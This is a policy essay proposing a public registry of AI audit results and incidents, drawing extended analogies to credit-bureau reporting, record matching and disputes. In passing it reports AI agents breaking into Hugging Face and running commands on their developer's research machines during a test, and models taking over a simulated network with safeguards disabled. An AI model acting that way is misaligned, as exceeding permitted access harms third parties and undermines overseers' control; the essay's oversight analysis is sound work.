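- **Passed with reservations:** it always ran the test, but once on a slightly older version than the one it released.
- **Failed:** it skipped the test for one release.
- **Not examined:** the auditor did not check, for instance because models used only inside the company were out of scope.
- **Result withheld:** the auditor finished, but the developer or auditor is keeping the outcome private.

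An entry marked "not examined" should always include the reason, because an auditor running out of time is very different from a developer refusing access. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal.

The Canadian institute's paper argues for maximum transparency but, as AISI summarises it, allows evaluators to withhold test material on weapons or hacking, to prevent misuse and to keep the material out of training data. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but they rarely justify hiding the result, because a registry can record a failure without publishing the questions.

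The registry must distinguish developers with clean audit records from those that have not been audited. If it shows only failures, a developer that failed one of two audits looks less safe than a competitor that has had none, and every developer has a reason to turn auditors away. Credit reporting avoids this problem because Metro 2's payment history has separate codes for a month paid on time and a month with no information. The registry could list the standards it covers and give every developer an entry under each, initially marked "not examined".

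### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

A short registry entry can leave out a lot, as AISI's December 2026 test shows. The institute built a simulated company network with no planted way in and told each model to take control of one part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the remaining run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

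A one-line entry might read: "GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest simulated network in 12 of 12 runs." That is accurate, but the test did not show that the product on sale can break into a well-defended company, which is what a hospital choosing an AI agent would probably conclude. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

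The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, leaves out that the safeguards were off, although the article mentions it. The five hours in the headline is also about a third of the median run time of 15.4 hours.

The result is still informative despite these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed every time, so the setup error cannot be the whole explanation. AISI also notes that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance. The result with safeguards off matters especially to an insurer, because a thief who stole a model's weights could run it without many of the developer's protections.

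A full entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Examiner | AISI, part of the UK government |
| Who paid | UK government, which funds AISI; any contribution from OpenAI to go here |
| Who chose the scope | AISI, which built the test with the security company SpecterOps; the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design |
| Access | Models with cyber safeguards disabled; no assurance level, because this was a test of models and not an audit of the company |
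| Standard | Take control of one part of a simulated company network; no pass mark |
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison; exact versions to go here |
| Conditions | No human or AI defenders; automated protection on; one standard security feature off for technical reasons; extra starting access from a setup error |
| Finding | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 successes in 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra: 11 in 12, with one run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
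| Reservations | Small network without cloud services, unlike most companies'; narrow goal; no measure of how much the models could help a human attacker |
| Expiry date | June 1, 2027, or sooner if OpenAI changes the models or AISI repeats the test without the error |
| Developer's reply | "None filed" until OpenAI sends one |

The finding is a count because AISI set no pass mark. A result of 12 out of 12 would be excellent for a company looking for weaknesses in its own network but a warning to a regulator. The registry should use "passed" and "failed" only when the standard included a threshold before the test began.

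Even a standard with a threshold can leave room for judgement. Under one of OpenAI's criteria, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Someone still has to decide whether a network with no defenders counts as hardened.

A buyer would also want to know how the models behave with safeguards on. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The registry should record these results in a separate entry linked to AISI's, because the developer produced them and they measure something else.

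AISI tested only OpenAI's models this time but expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, Anthropic's and Google's files should show "not examined" for this test, because otherwise OpenAI would look worse simply for having been tested.

### When results expire

People usually read an audit result as a statement about the present, so it can become false very quickly, whereas a record of a late payment stays true. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which each finding lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the certificate is flagged or downgraded when one of them changes materially.

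This would work well if developers reported the changes to the registry, but that brings back the problem of self-reporting, and there is no consensus on how big a change must be to count. Automated checks can help a little. One early tool, stampr-AI, looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a model's answers, so an outsider can sometimes tell that a company has swapped or altered the model.

A result can also become outdated because the test is no longer a good measure, even if the model stays the same. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real software bugs, had lost its value. Epoch AI (September 2026) gives the reasons in *SWE-bench Verified*: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the test programs that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty grading lowers them, so the registry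 could not correct old scores by subtracting a few points. It should instead be able to flag every result from a discredited test at once, while keeping the old scores visible.

NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping the data hidden should reduce leaks, but it won't fix bad grading.

Security audits also become less reliable over time because attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace continued for a year, attackers would have models that could handle tasks almost six times as long. An audit that found a developer's defences adequate at the start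 of that year would be weak evidence that they were still adequate at the end.

It seems reasonable for evaluation results and security audits to expire after six months by default. Findings about things that change more slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, could last a year. When a result expires, the entry should change to "not examined since [date of last examination]", so that an old pass stops counting and an old failure doesn't disappear.

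### Registering audits before they start

An AI developer can hire several auditors separately and publish only the most favourable result, whereas a bank can't do the same with its record of a borrower's payment before reporting it to the credit bureaus. Suppose a developer's practices are poor enough that 70% of competent auditors would fail them. If it hires four auditors and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

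Developers and evaluators usually sign confidential contracts that often restrict what the evaluator may publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. Audits also normally let a company fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, but someone who reads only the final report can't tell whether the developer was careful from the start or fixed its problems just before publication. The registry entry should therefore record both the original finding and the fix.

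The best remedy is to register each audit before it starts. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule for clinical trials in 2005, partly because companies were publishing favourable trials and burying others. For an AI audit, it could work like this:

1. Before receiving any non-public access, the examiner files the developer's name, the standard, the scope, the source of payment, the planned finishing date and any limits on publication.
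2. The registry gives the audit a number and publishes the entry. If the audit would reveal an unreleased product, the registry can keep the details sealed until release, but it still records the filing date.
3. The examiner files the result, or explains why the audit stopped early.
4. If nothing arrives by the finishing date plus a short grace period, the entry changes to "overdue", and then to "result withheld" if the examiner confirms that the work is complete.

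Brundage and colleagues recommend a related step, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. The registry needs this step because it prevents an auditor from changing the criteria afterwards, but it would not reveal unpublished audits, so the registry also needs a way to record those.

Developers could still get around advance registration by paying for an informal "readiness review" and registering an audit only once they were sure of passing. The registry could reduce this by requiring registration whenever an outsider gets non-public access to assess safety, whatever the work is called. It would need a law or a contract to enforce that requirement. Even then, the registry would not record a developer's internal trial audits, though a developer that fixes the problems it finds in them has at least improved its practices.

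### Examiners' independence

Lenders pay for credit reports, so a bureau has little reason to make a borrower look better than the records show. AI developers, however, often choose their own examiners and sometimes pay them. Similar arrangements have gone badly wrong in financial auditing. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen the consulting income as well as the audit fee.

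Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but find little evidence on which would work best. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would start. This would make each examiner less financially dependent on the developer it examines, but the developers as a group would still control the money unless someone else ran the fund.

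An unpaid examiner can also depend on a developer. AISI presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models without safeguards, and evaluators who want early access to the next model have a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. The registry should therefore record the examiner's past and planned work with the developer as well as any payment.

Examiners also rely on the developer's staff for information. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done.

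The three researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

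These accounts don't settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. The dismissals came too late to affect METR's report, which it had published in late August. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals could easily make other employees more cautious with the next examiner, because staff who don't know exactly what is allowed will tend to avoid anything that might not be.

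The agreement between developer and examiner should name the employees who may speak to the examiner, specify what they may share, and give them a private way to raise concerns. The registry could publish these terms when the audit is registered. If the developer later dismisses one of those employees over contact with the examiner, the registry should record the dismissal and both sides' explanations in the entry, without deciding between them.

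## Matching reports to the right event, model and company

An accurate record still does harm if it goes into the wrong file. When Elizabeth Smith's bank reports a late payment, a credit bureau has to identify her from the details the bank sent, because it has no master list of Americans to check them against. Those details are usually the ones Smith wrote on her application, perhaps years earlier.

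The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) notes that some trade lines lack one or more of the usual identifiers, which are name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. Even a complete set may not identify the right person. A borrower may change her name when she marries, or a bank clerk may swap two digits of her Social Security number. A father and son may share a first name, a surname and an address, and differ only in a middle name that neither uses on applications.

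The bureaus organise their databases in two ways. At least one bureau keeps a single file for each person and adds each incoming trade line to the file that fits best, even when some details disagree. The other design gives each person an internal number and keeps loans, public records, addresses and employers in separate databases. When a lender asks for a report, the bureau gathers every record with that person's number. The CFPB had no data on which design is more accurate. Software assigns the internal number by comparing names and addresses, so the number is only as reliable as that comparison.

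Both designs can produce a mixed file, which combines different people's records, so that a stranger's unpaid loan might appear among Smith's debts. They can also produce a split file, in which one person's records are stored in two or more places. This can easily happen when someone changes their name after a marriage or divorce, and it lasts until the bureau receives something that connects the old name to the new one. Smith has good reason to complain about a mixed file, but she may welcome a split file that hides her missed payments.

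A bureau may also mistake one debt for two if a bank sells Smith's unpaid balance to a debt buyer and both report it. Under Metro 2 policy, the buyer should name the original creditor so that the bureau can connect the two records, but this doesn't work if the buyer leaves the name out.

Court records were especially hard to match. By one estimate in the CFPB's 2012 paper, only 3% of them carried a Social Security number. According to the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), in July 2017, after a settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general, the bureaus began requiring every public record to have a name, an address, and either a Social Security number or a date of birth. In April 2018 they stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens, which left bankruptcies as the only public records in their reports.

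### The cost of matching on names

In February 2011 a salesman at a Nissan dealership told Sergio Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him a car because he was on "a terrorist list". The first page of his TransUnion credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A federal appeals court describes the incident in an opinion that TransUnion (2020) later filed with the Supreme Court.

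Ramirez merely shared a name with someone on the list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's June 2021 decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Another appeals court had already ruled against the company over the same practice in 2010, in a case where TransUnion's own files contained information showing that the alert was about somebody else.

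Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them $60 million. The Supreme Court threw out most of the case over who could sue, not over whether the matches were right. It held that people can sue for damages only if they have suffered a real injury, and TransUnion had never sent out the alerts for 6,332 members of the class, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains. That left 1,853 people whose alerts had reached a business. The parties settled, and the settlement received final approval in December 2022, according to LexBlog.

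A public AI registry would have no equivalent of those 6,332 unseen errors, because anyone could see a wrong match as soon as staff posted it.

In its 2021 opinion, the CFPB concluded that a company violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it matches records to people by name alone. It cited a court's estimate that more than 125,000 people in the United States are called David Smith. The risk of a mismatch is higher for some groups, because more of their members share the same surnames. A quarter of Hispanic Americans share 26 surnames, while a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans share 319.

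The CFPB withdrew that opinion on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, and does not appear to have reissued it. But NCLC (2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, and that the CFPB objected to issuing guidance in general, not to the reasoning in this opinion. The 2010 court ruling also still stands. A bureau that went back to matching on names alone would still risk losing in court, though it would face less risk from the CFPB, which does not plan to prioritise enforcing the guidance it withdrew.

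### Three matches for every report

A credit bureau matches a trade line to a person, while an AI registry would have to match each report to an event, a specific version of a model, and the company responsible for that model. An error at any of these steps can file the report under the wrong event, model version or company.

| Match | Most useful evidence | If staff wrongly separate records | If staff wrongly combine them |
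|---|---|---|---|
| Report to event | Victim, event date, what the system did | One incident counts as several | A second incident disappears into the first |
| Event to model version | The developer's logs | One version's failures look unrelated | An old version's failure counts against a new one |
| Model to company | Ownership, contracts, who set the permissions | A renamed product starts with an empty file | One company's failure appears in another's file |

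Developers would behave much like Smith. They would quickly report a competitor's incident that had been placed in their file, but would have little reason to report that one of their own was missing. The registry's staff would therefore have to look for split files themselves.

### Deciding when two reports describe one event

Reports of the same event often disagree. After a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, 54 workers were treated according to one headline, and 24 were sent to hospital according to another. A registry that required the number of victims to match would have recorded two accidents.

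Kumar and colleagues found that almost one in five candidate records for their Agent Incident Registry, released in September 2026, was a duplicate. They linked candidates that shared an exact identifier, a source or a quotation, gave the same vendor and date, or had similar titles. A curator then reviewed every proposed link. Two accounts of one event that matched in none of these ways would probably never have reached the curator as a pair.

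Their rules for what counts as one record are fairly simple:

- Several reports of the same event share one record.
- A campaign gets one record, however many malicious files, downloads or victims it involves.
- A security flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about whether anyone was harmed.

Kumar and colleagues also keep a list of the candidates merged into each record, so an outsider can check a merge and argue for reversing it. A credit bureau offers nothing like this to a borrower who wants to know why a stranger's loan is in her file.

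It is unclear how consistently other people would apply these rules. Kumar and colleagues publish no figure for how often two people working separately would agree, because their second reviewer did not work blind. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in how the catalog turns out. A new registry could measure agreement cheaply by having two people judge the same few hundred pairs of reports without seeing each other's answers.

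Repeated incidents need a further rule. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. Anthropic's 20 incomplete visa applications would fit this definition well. Twenty separate records would make the company's file look far worse than it should, but a single record dated August would hide the May application that nobody caught. One record with 20 dated variants would avoid both problems.

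### Software that suggests a match

Editors of the AI Incident Database link new reports to incidents by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could do the searching for them. Their method works as follows:

1. Join a report's title and text, and do the same for every incident in the database.
2. Convert each text into a long list of numbers, using a language model trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
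3. Measure how closely the report's numbers line up with each incident's.
4. Show the editor the incidents in order, with the closest first.

The researchers used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, training the models on three-quarters of the data and testing them on 475 reports. The best model put the right incident among its first three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a traditional keyword search. The paper's ranking scores imply that the model put the right incident first about 95% of the time. With only the reports' titles, its top-three score fell to 77.2%.

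These are impressive results for a small model running on an ordinary workstation, but the test was easier than an editor's job. Every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the software never had to recognise a new event. Editors have to do this often, since with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, roughly one report in five must have been the first about its incident. A ranked list always has something at the top, so an editor in a hurry could easily accept the top match and file a new incident under an old one.

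The scores may also overstate how accurate the software would be on new incidents. The average incident had almost five reports, and Russo and colleagues appear to have split the data into training and test sets by report rather than by incident. Most of the test reports therefore probably described incidents that were also covered in the training data.

A registry could reasonably use such software now to suggest matches. Before letting it make any decisions, the operator should test it on both old and new events, with "none of these" as a possible answer.

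### How strong is the evidence?

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published the standard theory of probabilistic matching in 1969. For each field, it compares the probability that two reports would agree if they described the same event with the probability that they would agree by coincidence if they described different events. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly agreement on that field favours a match.

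Suppose a new report and an existing record agree on three fields. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Field that agrees | Chance if same event | Chance if different events | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 |
| Dates within a week | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Model version | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |

The chance for the model version is only 0.60 even when the event is the same, because many reports would omit the version or get it wrong. If the fields are independent, the combined ratio is the product of the three:

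4.75 × 16 × 12 = 912

So agreement on all three fields is 912 times as likely if the reports describe the same event. That sounds conclusive, but most pairs of reports do not match, and the calculation has to start from there. If the registry holds about 1,000 events and the new report could be about any of them, the odds that a particular record is the right one are about 1 to 1,000 before anyone compares the fields. Afterwards they are:

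912 × 1/1,000 = 0.912

Odds of 0.912 to 1 are a probability of 0.912 / 1.912, or about 48%, so a match on three fields with a ratio of 912 is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A credit bureau starts from far longer odds because it has more than 200 million files, which is why a match on names alone is so weak.

Disagreement is also evidence. If the vendor and dates agree but the versions differ, the last ratio becomes 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers the total to 32 and the probability to about 3%.

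Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. Software links pairs of records that score above the upper threshold, treats pairs that score below the lower one as separate, and sends the rest to a person. Credit bureaus have to keep that middle group small because they receive more than a billion updates a month. A registry could set its thresholds so far apart that staff would read almost every plausible pair.

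Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that once we know whether two reports describe the same event, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Model version and vendor aren't independent, because two reports that name the same version must also name the same vendor. Agreement on the vendor therefore adds no evidence once the versions agree. The correct ratio is 16 × 12 = 192, which lowers the probability of a match from 48% to about 16%.

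Incidents also tend to cluster in time, because a newly released model reaches many users at once and one badly designed test can go wrong several times in a week. If different events involving the same version fall within a week of each other 20% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio for dates drops from 16 to 4, the total drops to 48, and the chance of a match is below 5%.

The best remedy is to ask for details that rarely match by chance. If two reports of the same event name the same victim 70% of the time, and reports of different events do so once in 1,000, a shared victim has a ratio of 700. Multiplying even the pessimistic total of 48 by 700 would raise the probability that the reports describe the same event to about 97%. A registry should therefore ask who was affected and exactly what the system did, because the vendor's name and the date are much weaker evidence.

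### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. A registry would have several accounts of it to match:

- OpenAI's own account, which is the main source on how it set up the test
- Hugging Face's account of what happened on its systems
- METR's investigation, published in late August
- OpenAI's notification to the EU authorities
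- California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November
- the press coverage, much of which repeats the other accounts

These reports should share one record, even though they appeared over about four months. Software that compared publication dates would probably split them, so it has to compare the dates they give for the event. The registry should also show which reports rely on others, because ten news stories that quote OpenAI's statement are still only one source for what happened.

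OpenAI has said that agents also ran commands on its own research machines that month. It is harder to decide whether this was part of the break-in or a second incident.

Both intrusions could go in a single record because they involved the same company's agents in closely connected circumstances, and Kumar and colleagues would give a whole campaign one record. But the computers belonged to different owners, the harm was different, and some basic questions would have different answers, such as when the affected party found out and which safeguard failed. Kumar and colleagues' rule for separating an attack from an earlier security flaw does not settle whether to use one record or two, even if staff stretch it to cover this case. The intrusions raise separate questions about harm, but OpenAI is a main source for both.

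Two event records under one parent record would work best. The parent record would describe the whole episode, and each event record would list its own victim, dates and severity. Readers could then count one episode or two events, as long as the registry labelled the totals clearly. Staff should settle this rule before a case arises, because OpenAI would prefer one incident in its file and its competitors would prefer two.

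### Finding the model version

Outsiders can rarely identify the model version behind an incident. The Philadelphia police could not even tell that an AI had written a murder tip they received. Public accounts also leave out most technical details. Kumar and colleagues could not establish which tools the agent had access to for any of their 487 records.

A product name isn't enough to identify a model either. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was the name of at least two versions. A developer may also run several versions at once, or build an agent from one model that plans and another that carries out the plan.

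The registry will therefore usually have to get the version from the developer's logs. If a victim files a report first, the registry should record the product and the date, mark the version "unknown" and ask the developer for it. If the developer declines, the registry should record that in the entry. Staff should not work out the version from the release calendar, because a wrong guess in the file would look the same as a confirmed fact. The registry should label each link between an event and a version to show whether it is based on logs that an outsider has checked, on the developer's statement alone or on an inference.

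Even if every incident is matched to the right model version, a hospital still won't know which incidents are relevant to its own plans. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, call linking incidents to deployed systems by tool or vendor name "the least reliable" approach. A popular model is involved in incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most relevant incident may involve a different company's model doing the same job. Their solution, developed by the AI governance company Trustible, uses a language model to briefly summarize what each system was for, then compares the summaries.

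This helps a buyer find useful precedents, but it can't be used to decide which developer's file a record belongs in. The registry should add a field for intended use, so that the hospital could search for incidents involving agents that handle patient records, whoever made them.

### Deciding which company is responsible

When two people take out a loan together, it appears in both credit files, normally with a note on each person's relationship to the account. That note can be wrong, for example when a lender lists an authorized user of a card as its owner. An AI registry should likewise list an incident involving two companies under both, and take particular care to record each company's role correctly.

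In the incident involving Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, an evaluator was running a model that another company had developed. The registry should put such an incident in both the evaluator's file and the developer's, listing the evaluator as "operator" and the other company as "developer". Filing it only under the developer might lead readers to blame that company for a test it did not design, while filing it only under the evaluator would leave evidence of the model's behaviour out of the developer's file.

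Fault depends on who set the model's permissions, whether the developer had switched off any safeguards for the test, and what the developer and evaluator had told each other about the risks. The record should include these facts where they are known, because the roles alone don't show who was at fault, and leave that judgment to readers. The evaluator also needs its own file, because the October 2026 federal practices cover organisations that evaluate highly capable agents as well as those that train them.

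Disagreements over causal roles would be common. Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records, nearly a quarter. It was unclear, for instance, whether the agent had acted or a person had acted on its output.

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. Suppose a start-up retrains one and sells it to a hospital, where the model deletes patient records. The original developer has no logs of the event, may never hear of it and cannot recall the copy. The developer may still be partly responsible if the model had the same tendency before retraining.

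If a start-up retrains another developer's model and the new version is involved in an incident, the registry should give that version its own entry, linked to the original. The incident would go in the start-up's file, and the original developer's file would list it separately as involving a version that someone else had modified. If the start-up had changed nothing, the original developer's file should say that its own model was involved. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, can show whether a copy is identical to the original, because changing even one number produces a different code. But someone has to provide the copy for checking.

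**Mergers and new names.** Companies and products change their names too. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX also bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December. A registry that matched on names would give Grok Build an empty file and leave Cursor's incidents under a name that customers no longer see. The same error occurs when a credit bureau splits a person's file after they marry and change their name, but a company could choose a new name partly to cause the split.

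Moving all of Cursor's history into SpaceX's file without explanation would also mislead readers, because SpaceX did not run the product when the earlier incidents happened. Those incidents should stay attached to the product and to the company that ran it at the time. SpaceX's file should also show them, labeled "before acquisition" with the purchase date. A customer choosing Grok Build could then see the tool's whole history, and a regulator assessing SpaceX could focus on what happened under SpaceX's management.

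Staff also need to confirm that a record is about the company. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, once reported that a Vermont building firm had filed for bankruptcy, but the person who had filed was a former employee.

### Permanent identifiers

Many of these errors would be easier to avoid if the registry gave every event, model version and company a permanent number and recorded its names as labels with start and end dates. Cursor and Grok Build would then be two names for one product number.

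Kumar and colleagues already give each event a number that they will never reuse. The Replit deletion, for example, is AIR-2025-0061. A registry would also need rules for corrections. If staff merge two records, they should keep both numbers and redirect one to the other. If they split a record, they should keep the original number as the parent of the new ones. Someone reading a court filing that cites an old number could then still find the right page.

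The registry could identify companies by the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms already use and that can be linked to a company's parent. Developers would have to register their model versions, preferably before release, and assign a new number whenever they made a material change to a model. The registry could also identify open-weight models by their fingerprints.

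Other databases will keep their own numbering. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues described plans for an incident identifier that several databases could share, because no single database could cover everything. Until such a system exists, each registry entry should list the numbers that other databases use for the same event.

Permanent numbers help match reports only if people include them in the reports. Only 3% of court records included a Social Security number at a time when nearly every American adult had one. The registry should therefore issue a number as soon as it receives the first notice of an incident, and ask the developer, the victim and any investigators to cite it. Software security researchers similarly cite CVE numbers, which identify publicly known vulnerabilities.

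The registry should also store its matches separately from the records, much as some credit bureaus use an internal number to connect several databases. Each match would include who made it, when and on what evidence. If staff later found that an incident belonged to a different developer, they would change one match and keep the old one in the history, with the reason for the correction.

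## Disputing a record

Credit bureaus depend on borrowers to catch many of the errors that automatic checks miss. Suppose Elizabeth Smith orders her credit report and finds a late payment on a card bill she paid on time. She can dispute the record with the bureau, the bank that supplied it, or both, and whoever receives the dispute has to investigate.

### What happens to a credit dispute

The CFPB (2012) describes five steps for a dispute that goes to a bureau:

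1. Smith makes her claim online, by phone or by post and chooses one or two of 29 reason codes, which cover complaints such as an account that isn't hers. If she phones or writes, an employee chooses the codes.
2. The bureau tries to settle the matter itself. It may accept a corrected address or a document that it can authenticate, or reject a claim that it has already investigated.
3. If it can't settle the matter, it has five business days from receiving the dispute to forward it to the bank. It uses e-OSCAR, an electronic network that four credit bureaus own. The form has room for the codes and up to 255 characters of explanation.
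4. An employee of the bank typically looks up the account in the bank's own records, then confirms, modifies or deletes the trade line.
5. The bureau updates Smith's file and sends her the result. The bank is supposed to send any change to the other bureaus it reports to.

The bureau generally has 30 days to finish. It must delete anything it finds to be wrong or incomplete, or cannot verify. If the bank never answers, the bureau removes the late payment from Smith's report, even if she did pay late.

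The 255 characters amount to about 45 words, which is plenty to dispute a missed phone payment but very little to explain a loan that a former spouse took out. In 2011, only 26% of the disputes on e-OSCAR included any such text, and the bureaus generally did not forward the letters and statements that people mailed them. The form can now carry attachments.

In 2011, the three national bureaus received about 8 million contacts from people disputing their files. Many people disputed several items, which led to between 32 and 38 million investigations. The bureaus settled or rejected 15% of disputes themselves and passed the other 85% to furnishers. The industry's figures on dispute outcomes go back to 2002.

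| Outcome | 2002 | 2004 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher confirmed the record | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Furnisher modified it | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Furnisher deleted it | 10.5% | 18% | 13% |
| Furnisher deleted it because of fraud | – | – | 0.5% |
| Furnisher did not answer in time | 16% | 6% | 4% |

The 61% modification rate may overstate how often consumers won, because many large furnishers automatically send the latest balance whenever a dispute arrives. If Smith disputes a late payment from March, the bank may update her balance, leave the late payment alone and count the record as modified. Consumers won about 14% of these disputes if no modification gave them what they asked for, and about 75% if every modification did. These figures leave out the disputes that nobody answered, which consumers won by default.

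### When the furnisher judges its own record

Consumer advocates mainly object that the company that made the error gets to judge it. The bureaus generally follow the furnisher's answer, giving its word more weight than the consumer's. If the mistake is in the bank's own ledger, an employee who checks the disputed record against that ledger will wrongly confirm that the record is correct.

The bureaus reply that the codes fairly summarize most disputes. In 2012 they also said that forwarding documents would raise technical and privacy problems, and that they could not easily tell whether a document was authentic. More recently they have stressed that credit repair companies challenge accurate records in bulk. These are good reasons to ask the bank first, since it usually has the best records of the account, but they do much less to justify relying on its answer alone when a borrower has sent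 evidence that it is wrong.

ProPublica (2026) describes such a case. Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. Her score fell by roughly 85 points. The loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible for it, but all three bureaus said they had verified that the debt was hers. She sued them in January 2026.

Investigating disputes properly costs money. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items. If they had handled every item by hand, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since hired more workers.

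### The case against Experian

In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (January 2025), the CFPB accused Experian of accepting furnishers' answers even when they made no sense. Some furnishers, for example, said that a borrower had first fallen behind on a loan a month after paying it off. According to the complaint, Experian sometimes edited such answers to look consistent, without asking the furnisher what had happened. The CFPB also alleged that Experian forwarded more than 2 million disputes late between January 2018 and October 2021.

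The CFPB also alleges that Experian let deleted records return to consumers' reports. Suppose a bank deletes a disputed debt from Smith's file and then sells the account to a debt buyer, which reports it again. According to the CFPB, Experian blocked a deleted item only if the same furnisher resubmitted it, and had no procedure for comparing the original creditor, the balance or the date of first delinquency, any of which might have shown that it was the same debt. Smith would then find the same error on her report under an unfamiliar company's name.

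Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The CFPB asked to pause the case after its leadership changed, but a judge refused in March 2025, as Law360 reported. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that the agency dismissed six other credit reporting cases and kept this one.

The court dismissed some claims over time limits but let the agency amend its complaint, and in October 2025 it rejected Experian's latest attempt to have the case dismissed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lists the case as still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) scheduled a hearing in May on Experian's motion to compel the production of evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

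### Why complaint counts are not error rates

Credit reporting accounted for 46% of complaints to the CFPB in 2016 and over 90% in 2024, according to Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025). The number of complaints depends partly on how many people check their files, how many firms file complaints for them and how easy it is to complain, so this rise alone doesn't show that credit files became much less accurate. In 2026 the CFPB added warning screens that people must click through before filing, which could reduce complaints even if accuracy doesn't improve. Four senators objected to the screens in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

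The share of complaints that end in relief, such as a corrected record, is also a poor measure of accuracy. ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, a drop too large to be explained by more accurate files. TransUnion's rate fell by about half in 2025, which the company attributes to a new process for complaints from third parties. Equifax, which had just agreed to a binding order from the CFPB, showed no similar drop. This suggests that relief depends heavily on whether a regulator is monitoring the company, though three companies are too few to be sure. From January 2025 to February 2026, more than 2.7 million complaints about credit reporting ended without relief.

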